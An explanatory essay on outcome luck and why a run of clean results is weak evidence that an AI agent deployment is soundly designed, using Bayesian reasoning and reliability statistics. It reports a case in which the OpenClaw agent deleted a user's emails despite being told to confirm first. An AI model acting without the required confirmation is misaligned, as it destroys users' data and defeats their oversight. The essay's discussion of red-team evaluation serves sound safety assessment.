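# Outcome luck and the judging of AI agent deployments by short-run results

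## Good decisions, good results and agent systems

Outcome luck is the part of a result that the quality of the decision or design behind it does not explain. It causes trouble when people judge a decision by its result. An unsound system of AI agents will often run for some weeks without breaking, so a team that judges its design by those weeks can easily mistake a bad design for a good one.

Suppose an online retailer gives an AI agent write access to its live order database so that the agent can correct addresses and cancel duplicate orders. The agent can also issue small refunds with human approval. It handles six hundred requests in a month, with no customer complaints and no lost data. The team then calls the design proven and extends the agent's access to the payment system. The team does not know that the agent's credentials also let it delete whole tables, or that the approval step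 doesn't cover deletions. Nobody has ever tried to restore the nightly backup. No request that month came close to causing a mass deletion, so the results would have been the same if someone had fixed these problems beforehand.

### Agents, architectures and safeguards

An agent system is one or more AI models that act through tools, together with the software, permissions and people around them. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the core of such a system as a loop with five parts: a model that chooses actions, a memory, a set of tools, a set of verifiers, and the environment in which the tools act. On each turn, the software collects an observation from the environment, retrieves relevant information from memory, and passes both to the model, which proposes an action. After the verifiers check the proposal, a tool carries it out, which changes the environment and the memory for the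 next turn. At the retailer, the observation is a customer's request, the proposed action is a database command, and the only verifier is the rule that sends refunds to a human.

The deployment architecture is the set of agents, tools, permissions, checks and human approvals that make up an agent system for a particular use, and how they connect. A safeguard is any part of the architecture meant to prevent, catch or limit harm, such as a permission limit, an approval step, a monitor or a backup. The control design is the whole set of safeguards and how they should work together. The retailer's approval step may work perfectly, but the control design is at fault because the agent's permissions allow deletion and the approval rule doesn't cover it.

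Xu ranks agents' actions by how reversible they are and how much they can affect, from read-only queries up to writes, deployments and payments, and proposes that the riskier ones trigger further checks or a human's confirmation. In the retailer's month the most dangerous action never came up, so even if there had been safeguards against it, they would not have been triggered.

### A good decision and a good outcome

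Decision analysis applies probability and the decider's own values to hard choices. In *Engineering Good Decisions*, Abbas, Horvitz, Spetzler and colleagues (2026) credit the name to Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who held that a probability expresses a person's state of knowledge, not an objective frequency. On that view, a decision should be graded by the probabilities the decider could have held at the time. Howard defined a good decision as a logical one, given the decider's uncertainties, values and preferences, and a good outcome as one that is "profitable or otherwise highly valued", as quoted in Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision*. The first definition does not refer to the second, and in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*, Howard concluded that nobody can rate a decision from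 the quality of its outcome.

The psychologist Ward Edwards argued in 1984 that people make all real decisions under uncertainty, so a decision is a bet, and whether it is a good one "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". He called this a very familiar elementary point. Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the passage in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They also quote the French logician Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people fail to tell fortune from wisdom.

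Edwards's mention of stakes matters because a bet that will probably win is still a poor one if the losses are much bigger than the wins. National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation officials, leaves out stakes when it describes the correct play in poker as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51 percent. Agents with write access can easily face bets with small gains and large losses, since ten thousand corrected addresses do not make up for one lost order table.

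A design also differs from a single decision because its risk recurs on every run. Here, a design is sound if the chance of serious harm over the whole of its intended use is low enough for the stakes. A sound design doesn't show that the team decided well in adopting it, since a careless team may copy one without knowing why it is sound. A careful team may also have had good reasons to adopt a design that turns out to be unsound.

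A design can be sound or unsound and its results good or bad, which gives four combinations. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), a statistician's column on judging decisions, gives blunt names to the four equivalent combinations for decisions.

A sound design with a good result is a "deserved win". If the retailer had limited the agent's credentials to one order at a time, sent every deletion to a human, and practised restoring the backup, and the month had then passed without incident, the design would have been part of the reason.

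A sound design with a bad result is a "bad beat". Suppose the same careful retailer's database software has an unknown fault, which scrambles forty orders while the agent is editing them. Staff restore the orders within the hour, but two parcels have already gone to the wrong address. The safeguards worked as intended and kept the damage small. A manager who sees only the two parcels may still scrap the design, or demand human approval for every edit, which tired reviewers will soon grant without reading.

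An unsound design with a good result is "dumb luck", as with the retailer in the opening example. The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* gives the everyday example of someone who drives for a year without insurance and has no accident. According to the *Amstat News* column, this is the most damaging of the four combinations, because the reward arrives before anyone has noticed the flaw. The driver may well skip the insurance again, and the retailer has already moved on to payments.

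The remaining combination, an unsound design with a bad result, is called "just deserts". A real example from February 2026 involved one person's email, not a company's live systems. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her inbox and, as Fortune (2026) reported, had told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting her mail without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. Afterwards she called it a rookie mistake. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had grown overconfident because the workflow "had been working on my toy inbox for weeks".

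OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the entry in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only a reported attempt to delete. Either way, the safeguard was an instruction to the agent, and when the agent did not follow it, nothing else stopped the deletions in time. By Yue's account, the same workflow had run well for weeks on a different inbox. Those good results were weak evidence of how the agent would treat real mail.

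Outcome luck is related to what philosophers call resultant luck, meaning luck in how a person's actions turn out. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel asked whether a driver who neglected his brakes and killed a child is more to blame than one who neglected them and met nobody. Outcome luck raises a question about evidence rather than blame, in this case what we can infer about the second driver's brakes from his safe arrival.

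### Resulting

Poker players call the mistake "resulting". Annie Duke, a former professional player who had trained in psychology, did the most to spread the word outside poker. In a 2017 Nautilus interview, *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions*, she described it as drawing too tight a connection between the quality of an outcome and the quality of the decision.

Duke opens *Thinking in Bets* (Random House) with this example, in a chapter titled "Life Is Poker, Not Chess". Near the end of Super Bowl XLIX, the 2015 championship game of American football, the Seattle Seahawks were four points behind with 26 seconds left. They were one yard short of a touchdown that would have put them ahead. Their coach, Pete Carroll, had the quarterback throw a pass. A defender caught it, and Seattle lost. Headlines called it the worst play in Super Bowl history. Duke asks what the same newspapers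 would have printed if a Seattle player had caught the ball. She thinks the call was close to brilliant. Whether she is right depends on how often such passes go wrong and on what the other available plays offered, neither of which can be determined from this one interception.

The title of that chapter refers to a difference in what players can learn from losing. A chess player who loses has almost certainly made a bad move and can look for it, whereas a poker player can lose a hand after playing it perfectly. Even in chess, a win doesn't show that the player chose good moves, since the opponent may just have played worse. Strong poker players have adapted to the role of luck in their game. According to the *Amstat News* column, when they discuss a difficult hand they describe the situation but leave out what they did and how the hand ended, so that the listener has only the decision to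 judge.

Duke thinks results have some value, but she objects to reading a lot into a small sample. She says fifteen car accidents in a year would convince her that someone drives badly, but she could conclude little from one. Her objection leaves open how large a sample has to be.

### Hindsight bias and survivorship

Outcome bias is rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, when the result gives no relevant information about how good the decision was. People often confuse it with hindsight bias, in which knowing a result makes it seem more likely to have happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short scenarios, told some of them the ending, and asked them what probability others who did not know the ending would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

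Baron and Hershey distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias by how the result affects the judgement. In hindsight bias, knowing the result changes people's estimate of the odds, which may then change their view of the decision. In outcome bias, the result changes their view of the decision directly, even when the odds are fixed and known. Baron and Hershey's experiments isolated this direct effect.

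Suppose an engineer at the retailer had warned that the agent had about a one in ten chance of deleting something important within the month. If a manager says after the quiet month that "it was never really that risky", and only the quiet month has lowered her estimate, she is showing hindsight bias. Another manager who says "yes, it was one in ten, but it was still a good call because it worked" is showing outcome bias. She is harder to argue with, since she already accepts the engineer's figure and a better estimate of the risk would not change her mind. The two biases can also combine and distort the judgement more than either would alone.

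Survivorship bias comes from which cases an observer gets to see, for example when only the teams whose agents behaved well give talks about them. It can mislead even someone who judges every case correctly.

### Why agent systems invite the mistake

Duke's example of a clear decision is a bet on a fair coin that pays two dollars for a win and costs one for a loss. It would still be a good bet after ten losses in a row. In most real decisions, she adds, nobody has examined the coin. Likewise, a team with a new agent system can usually list the stakes but does not know the odds, so it relies on the results it has.

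The same request, under the same architecture, can end well one day and badly the next. Xu lists several causes, including random sampling of the model's output, tool failures, and changes to websites and other parts of the agent's environment. Small errors also compound over a long task. People used to conventional software may underestimate this variation, because an ordinary program that passes a test today will usually pass it tomorrow.

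Serious failures are likely to be rare in any agent design that stays in use long enough to be praised, because an agent that caused serious harm every day would soon be withdrawn. The unsound designs that remain in service are mostly those whose faults cause harm only when a request is unusual or two errors occur together. If an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing serious harm on each task, and the tasks are independent, it has about a three in four chance of completing 600 tasks without causing serious harm.

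Good results also arrive quickly and are easy to count. The retailer can put six hundred closed requests on a dashboard before anyone has tested the backup. Xu describes a practice in which teams log their agents' full runs and continuously mine the failures for improvements. This is sensible, but it misses runs that went well only because nobody made a request that would have caused a failure. The *Amstat News* column recommends auditing good outcomes the same way as bad ones, arguing that a good outcome from a shaky process is the surest way to get that process repeated.

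Mining failures also keeps the system changing. The improvements Xu has in mind include better prompts, new tools, better verifiers and further training of the model. Each may be worth making, but each means that last month's results came from a slightly different system. The retailer's move into payments is an extreme case, because none of the team's six hundred quiet results came from an agent with access to the payment system.

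Several kinds of evidence could help the retailer find out whether its design is sound. Probability theory shows how much can be concluded from a series of results. Experiments on human judgement, field studies and case histories show how people treat lucky results in practice. More direct evidence about the agents comes from repeated runs of the same task, public incident databases, and logs in which a reviewer can find runs that reached the right result by breaking a rule. Some arguments combine several of these sources into a case for or against a particular control design.

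## When a result is evidence about the design behind it

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how far a sample of any size should change anyone's mind. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses, here that a design is sound and that it is unsound. Even odds mean a 50% chance that the design is sound, and odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the design is sound than if it is unsound. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

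A good result supports a design only to the extent that a bad design would have been less likely to produce it. To judge what a quiet month shows, a team can ask how often an unsound design would have had the same month. At the retailer, the answer is nearly always, because no request tested the agent's excessive permissions. The likelihood ratio for that fault is about 1, so the six hundred closed requests are almost no evidence about it.

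### A clean pilot of two designs

Suppose the retailer is piloting a new version of its order agent, and a serious failure would cost $10,000 to fix. Such a failure happens on average once in 500 runs under design A and once in 5,000 under design B. The team doesn't know which design it has and thinks the two are equally likely. It runs 300 requests and nothing goes wrong.

The probability of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − 1/500)^300, or about 0.55, under A and (1 − 1/5,000)^300, or about 0.94, under B. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7 in favour of B. The team started with even odds, which become 1.7 to 1, so the clean runs raise the probability of B only from 50% to about 63%.

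| Clean runs in a row | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio for B | Probability of B, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 6.1 | 86% |
| 1,660 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 20 | 95% |

Reaching a ratio of 20 takes about 1,660 clean runs, more than five times the length of the pilot. Design B, the better design, completes that many runs without a failure only 72% of the time, so a team using it may well never get the record that would prove it is better.

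Failures change the odds much faster. Exactly one failure in 300 runs is about six times as probable under A as under B, so that result would lower the probability of B from 50% to about 15%.

The starting odds matter too. If only one in ten of the designs that reach a pilot is as good as B and the rest are like A, 300 clean runs raise the probability of B from 10% to 16%, and 1,660 clean runs raise it to about 69%.

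All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the pilot's requests resemble the ones to come. If all 300 requests were address corrections, and the serious failures come only from cancellations, the likelihood ratio goes back to 1, and another thousand address corrections would not change that.

### Small steady gains and rare large losses

Suppose that design A also saves $5 more per run than B because it skips a check. Failures cost A an average of $20 a run ($10,000 divided by 500) and cost B $2. The $18 difference is larger than the $5 saving, so A is worse by $13 a run on average.

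The retailer, which knows neither failure rate, tries the designs side by side for 300 runs each. On average, A should finish $3,900 behind. But the most likely single result is that neither design fails and A finishes $1,500 ahead. A also finishes ahead whenever B fails at least as often as A. A looks better in about 57% of such pilots, and in about 82% of pilots with 100 runs per design. A manager who picks the design with the better figures will therefore usually pick the wrong one, even though every figure is accurate. A saves money on every run, so a short pilot measures the saving well, but most of the losses that should decide the choice have not happened yet.

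The same goes for any design that gains a small amount *g* on every run and loses a large amount *L* with a small probability *p*. It loses money on average whenever *pL* is greater than *g*. Its chance of getting through *n* runs without a loss is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which does not depend on *L*. If A's failures were a tenth as frequent and ten times as expensive, its average cost would be the same, but its chance of completing a 300-run pilot without a failure would rise from 55% to 94%. A design is more likely than not to have no failures until it has run about 0.7/*p* times, or about 350 times for A.

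People often make this trade without realizing it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the economist Bengt Holmström said he thought one likely cause of the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, among many, was that the company had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Under such pressure, he said, a slight delay in repairing a faulty part may appear to carry minimal risk, especially if the part belongs to a backup system. A team that puts off a restore test or drops an approval step is making the same sort of bet. The few minutes it saves each time are visible immediately.

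### The case for judging by results

There is still a strong case for judging by results, and Baron and Hershey present much of that case themselves. They distinguish between information that only the decider has, information that only a later judge of the decision has, and information that both have. When the decider knew a lot that the judge can't see, the result is a clue to what the decider knew. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle launch ended in an accident can reasonably guess at first that the decision to launch was bad. To show that people overuse results, Baron and Hershey had to rule out this use of results as clues to hidden information, so they gave their subjects all the relevant information that the decider had.

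Most people who have to judge an agent system are outsiders in this sense. A customer or a company's board rarely sees the permissions or the approval rules, and the people who do see them may have reasons to describe them favorably. Baron and Hershey think results are especially useful when decision-makers are motivated to deceive their evaluators. A vendor can write a convincing account of its safeguards whether or not they work, but it would be much harder to fake a year in which the customer's own order table stayed intact.

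People can also learn the odds from results. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Someone who doesn't know what proportion of the cards are red can learn about it by drawing, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing. They add that this kind of learning needs a series of similar decisions. An agent system makes many such decisions.

In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), the same two psychologists criticised research on this kind of judgement for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". In its strict form, the fallacy is to conclude that a design is sound because sound designs have quiet months and this design had one. That inference is invalid, but the probabilistic version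 can be good reasoning. By Bayes' rule, a quiet month raises the probability that a design is sound, as long as unsound designs have fewer quiet months. The mistake is to draw the conclusion without asking how often unsound designs have them.

Economists have a more formal defence, which concerns pay. An employer can see what the work brings in but not how hard the worker tries. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) shows that a further signal allows a better contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort beyond what the payoff already carries. This is now known as the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal can be worth having. One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down, so it makes sense to pay him by how long it runs. If the employer can also find out which part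 failed, the contract should pay the repairman more when that part was outside his control.

In the lecture, Holmström showed that the best contract in a simple version of the model depends on the result only through the likelihood ratio. The worker gets a bonus when the result is more probable under high effort than under low effort, and a penalty when it is less probable. He found this surprising because the employer in the model already knows how much effort the contract will produce, and so has nothing to infer. The principle is about incentives, but someone judging the worker can use the same ratio to infer effort from the result.

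Results matter in Holmström's model because effort is hidden. An employer who could observe the effort would put it in the contract. When an employer can observe only part of it, the principle supports using both those observations and the results, not results alone. Holmström notes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides. For the retailer, this means checking the agent's permissions as well as counting the requests it closes.

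It also helps to identify which safeguard a result is evidence about. In the lecture, Holmström considers an insured person whose precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes. The break-in is evidence about the precautions, and the size of the loss adds nothing to it. Similarly, if an agent deletes orders without approval, the deletion is evidence about the approval step, while the number of orders that stay lost is mostly evidence about the backup.

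### Where the case breaks down

A short record can be strong evidence against a frequent fault. If design B were compared with a design that failed once in 100 runs, 300 clean runs would favor B by a likelihood ratio of about 19, compared with 1.7 when the alternative is design A. An outsider who knows nothing else about a system can reasonably use a clean pilot to rule out faults that would have shown up several times by then, but it is a mistake to treat the pilot as evidence about rare faults as well.

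A safeguard's record is no use for judging it if there were no demands, meaning occasions on which someone needed it to work. Holmström's 1979 paper gives a similar example from farming. If a natural disaster destroys the crop, the size of the harvest carries no information about how hard the farm workers tried. Likewise, a month in which nobody had to restore anything provides no evidence about whether the retailer's backup works.

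Results also lose their value as evidence once the judge has better information. If an engineer has read the agent's credentials and seen that they allow it to delete whole tables, she learns nothing more about that permission from a month without incidents.

How hard results are to fake depends on who produces and measures them. Holmström describes how Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily and rewarded growth, until some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test. An order table that the customer checks itself is fairly safe from such faking, but a count of closed requests is less safe if the team or the agent can close a request without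 dealing with it.

A better result isn't always better evidence for the design either. In some versions of Holmström's model, a high payoff suggests that times were good and the worker slacked. Similarly, design A at the retailer saves $5 more per run than the other design because it skips the check, so an unusually large saving may be a reason to look for a missing safeguard.

Baron and Hershey think that judging by results is usually fairly harmless, except when something consequential depends on the judgement. Deciding whether to give an agent access to the payment system is such a case. Most organisations investigate only when something goes wrong, which Holmström points out can be sensible because it saves the effort of investigating every time. Under that policy, 55% of 300-run pilots of design A would not be investigated.

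### Choosing the best of many

So far the retailer has had one or two designs to judge. If a company tries twenty and keeps the one with the best month, that month was probably partly luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations confirmed.

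How far a winner will fall back depends on how much of the spread in scores is real:

real share = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of luck)

Suppose the true accuracy of several agent designs varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a short test adds random error with a standard deviation of 6. True differences then account for 4 ÷ (4 + 36), or one tenth, of the variance in scores. On average, the best of four designs will score about 6.5 points above the group's average, but only about 0.65 of those points will be real. Its score will therefore drop by nearly 6 points on fresh tasks, even if nobody changes the design. With sixteen designs, the top scorer's lead grows to about 11 points, of which about 1.1 are real. A test with sixteen times as many tasks reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 1.5 points and raises the real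 share to 64%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in AI systems that revise themselves. Small Qwen language models wrote four new versions of their own instructions at a time, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. The researchers also checked accuracy on 600 separate items that played no part in the choice. The final version's test score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the separate items when the test set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although any single estimate could still easily be off by about 6 points.

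Fresh tasks work because they separate two questions that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says people tend to confuse: which candidate looked best on the tasks used to choose it, and how well the whole procedure of tuning and choosing will do on new tasks. In the paper's experiments, the difference sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned system beat the default one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same problem in public rankings. A company could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best. In that paper's simulations, the expected top score rose with the number of variants.

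When luck is moderate and similar for every candidate, the top scorer is the best choice, and the buyer only has to discount the score. But sometimes the top scorer is a worse choice than the runners-up. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu modeled this in 2012, and *A normative theory of luck* (2023) explains their model. In it, success depends on merit and on some process, such as word of mouth, that magnifies early luck. If that process varies more than merit does, the very top performers are mainly those whose luck it magnified most. Liu found a similar pattern among 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 chart. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40 to 45, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 did best with their next single.

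Rare large losses can make a bad design rank first without any such process. Suppose ten teams use design A and ten use design B, for 300 runs each, and the company ranks them by money saved. Any A team without a failure beats every B team by at least $1,500. The chance that all ten A teams have a failure is less than one in 2,000, so the top team will almost certainly use A. If the company then moves everyone to that team's design, each B team that switches will lose an average of $13 a run.

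A longer period of success is better evidence of good design only if luck varies over that period. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill, and replaced the worst-performing tenth with new firms every period. When each firm's luck changed every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, because each period was a separate test. When each firm instead kept one draw of luck for life, from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, the share rose at first but later fell back towards one half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were then less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. Lasting luck did not have this effect when extreme values were rare. An agent system can have lasting luck too, for example if it serves a department whose requests are always simple, and twelve months without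 problems there may be closer to one test of the design than to twelve.

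## What a record without failures can prove

Suppose for now that every run of an agent system is a separate test, with the same chance *p* of a serious failure each time. As in the pilot of two designs, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean record, meaning a series of runs in which nobody observed a failure, is very unlikely. A team with such a record can therefore rule out large values of *p*. By the usual convention it rules out any value that would have produced the record less than 5% of the time, which leaves an upper limit:

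upper limit on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the short version the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

For 300 clean runs the limit is just under 1%. For the retailer's month of 600 it is 0.5%, or one serious failure in every 200 requests. An agent at that limit would cause three serious failures in an average month, and the retailer's one quiet month does not rule such an agent out. The rarer the failure, the longer the record has to be:

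| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence | Clean runs needed, 99% confidence | Time at 600 runs a month, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5 months |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 | 23,024 | 25 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 50 months |

If each serious failure costs $10,000, as in the pilot, 300 clean runs rule out only designs whose failures cost more than about $99 per run on average.

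"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, but that chance also depends on how likely a low rate was before the runs. Suppose nine in ten designs fail on average once in 100 runs and the tenth never fails. If a design picked at random completes 300 runs without a failure, there is still a 31% chance that it is one of the ones that fail.

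A clean record is also a weak guide to the future. Suppose a team starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* clean requests, the probability that the next *m* will all be clean is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1). After 600 clean requests, the chance that the next 600 will all be clean is only about one half.

### Failures too rare to test for

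The rule of three also works for time. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in *T* years on average, a team has to run it for about 3*T* years without a failure. Engineers who build software for aircraft and trains faced this problem decades before anyone deployed AI agents.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

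In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

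Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its faults. Butler and Finelli tried such models on published data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

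Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Better statistical models of reliability can't solve this problem, because the failures provide so little information.

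Testing can meet the same target in a practical amount of time only for the few systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a day and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input. A team could similarly test an agent that closes the accounts once a month by running it thousands of times on copies of old accounts. But someone has to check whether each result was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than the run.

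The same calculation applies to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used that figure in their 2016 study of road testing. By the rule of three, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the company would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

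Few agent systems need to be as reliable as an airliner, but many run far more often than an airliner flies. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, and the company can accept one lost database in ten years. It needs a failure rate below 1 in 10 million tasks. To show that from the record alone, it would have to run the agents for 30 years without losing a database.

### Starting from partial beliefs

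A team usually knows something about a system before its first run, and that knowledge can reduce the number of clean runs the team needs. But Bayes' rule requires a full prior, which is a probability for every possible failure rate. An engineer who has read the agent's permissions may have good grounds for one or two of those probabilities, but would have to make up the rest.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. She then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test results.

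Suppose an engineer at the retailer has narrowed the agent's permissions and is now 75% confident that it will cause a serious failure at most once in 50,000 runs. She has no view about the other 25%. The retailer wants to claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 5,000. The least favourable prior puts her 75% at exactly 1 in 50,000, the worst rate that her belief allows. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 5,000. A system there breaks the claim, but it is still more likely to produce a clean record than any worse system. Her starting odds are 3 to 1, and the rest is Bayes' rule:

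odds after *n* clean runs = 3 × [(1 − 1/50,000) ÷ (1 − 1/5,000)]^*n*

After a month of 600 clean requests, her confidence has risen only from 75% to 77%. It reaches 95% after about 10,250 clean requests. Someone who relies on the record alone needs about 15,000. Her work on the permissions therefore saves about a third of the testing, but only if her initial 75% is justified.

An assessor with weaker prior beliefs can need many more clean runs to reach the same confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) examines how many clean runs would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 runs will also succeed. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602. One who will vouch for only a few of the probabilities that prior assigns needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which ones.

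After a failure, many teams would fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete. The remaining data contain no such failures, so standard estimates from them are far too optimistic.

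Under a more cautious rule, which Salako and Muhammad take from earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright, the assessor counts the failure and assumes that the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total number of runs required from 4,602 to 9,229, and a second raises it to 13,855. If the assessor's beliefs are too vague, a single failure can make the claim impossible to support no matter how many successes follow, because her beliefs don't rule out a very unreliable system.

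### When runs are not separate tests

Runs often succeed or fail together, though so far each has counted as a separate test. One customer may send twenty nearly identical requests, or a corrupted file may spoil every run that reads it.

Kaur gives the standard approximate correction for grouped tests, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the average group size and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The retailer's 300 runs would then count as about 88 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 3.3%.

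Published safety results have this problem too. In 2023 Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led its Claude 2 model to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts produced such a response about half the time. Kaur notes that these figures support an estimate of the share of prompts that can cause harm, between 0.33% and 3.09%. They don't show what share of responses are harmful, which matters more to users.

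In the extreme case, every run has the same result as the first, so a thousand runs provide no more evidence than one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands could then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

This matters whenever an assessor can't rule out that her runs are correlated. Suppose the retailer's engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the runs are positively correlated. On the most cautious reading, that 5% is the chance that the system fails more often than claimed and its runs all turn out alike. Her confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000 now rises from 75% to a peak of about 90% after some 18,000 clean runs, then falls to 67% after 100,000.

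More good results lower her confidence because the system she hoped she had would be unlikely to produce such a long record without failures. A system that fails once in 50,000 runs has only about a 14% chance of completing 100,000 without a failure. A worse system whose runs all succeed or all fail together would almost certainly do so. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may also have been too easy to be representative, or that the people checking the results may have missed failures.

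A few isolated failures can therefore be more reassuring than none. They show that the tests are hard enough to make the system fail and that someone notices when it does. In Salako and Zhao's calculations for driverless cars, an assessor who is unsure whether outcomes are independent can eventually become almost certain of a claim only if the record contains some failures.

The exception is software simple enough to have no faults, such as some nuclear reactor protection systems. An assessor who starts with real confidence that the software is faultless keeps that confidence as clean runs accumulate, although doubts about correlation between runs still limit how high it can rise. Salako and Zhao rule out faultless software for driverless cars because the cars rely on machine learning. The same reasoning applies to an agent built on a language model.

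### Tests that separate good systems from bad ones

If simply running a system is a slow way to learn about it, better tests may help. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, studied red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model do something harmful. Her main example is a test of 520 prompts, the same number as in AdvBench, a widely used set.

Suppose one model produces harmful output on 1 in 1,000 of such prompts and another on 1 in 2,000. Kaur calculates the likelihood ratio by dividing the probability of a result under the riskier model by its probability under the safer one, so a ratio below 1 favours the safer model. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77. That is 1.3 to 1 in favour of the safer model, which raises its probability from 50% to only 56%. One harmful output in the 520 gives a ratio of 1.54, which is somewhat stronger evidence in favour of the riskier model.

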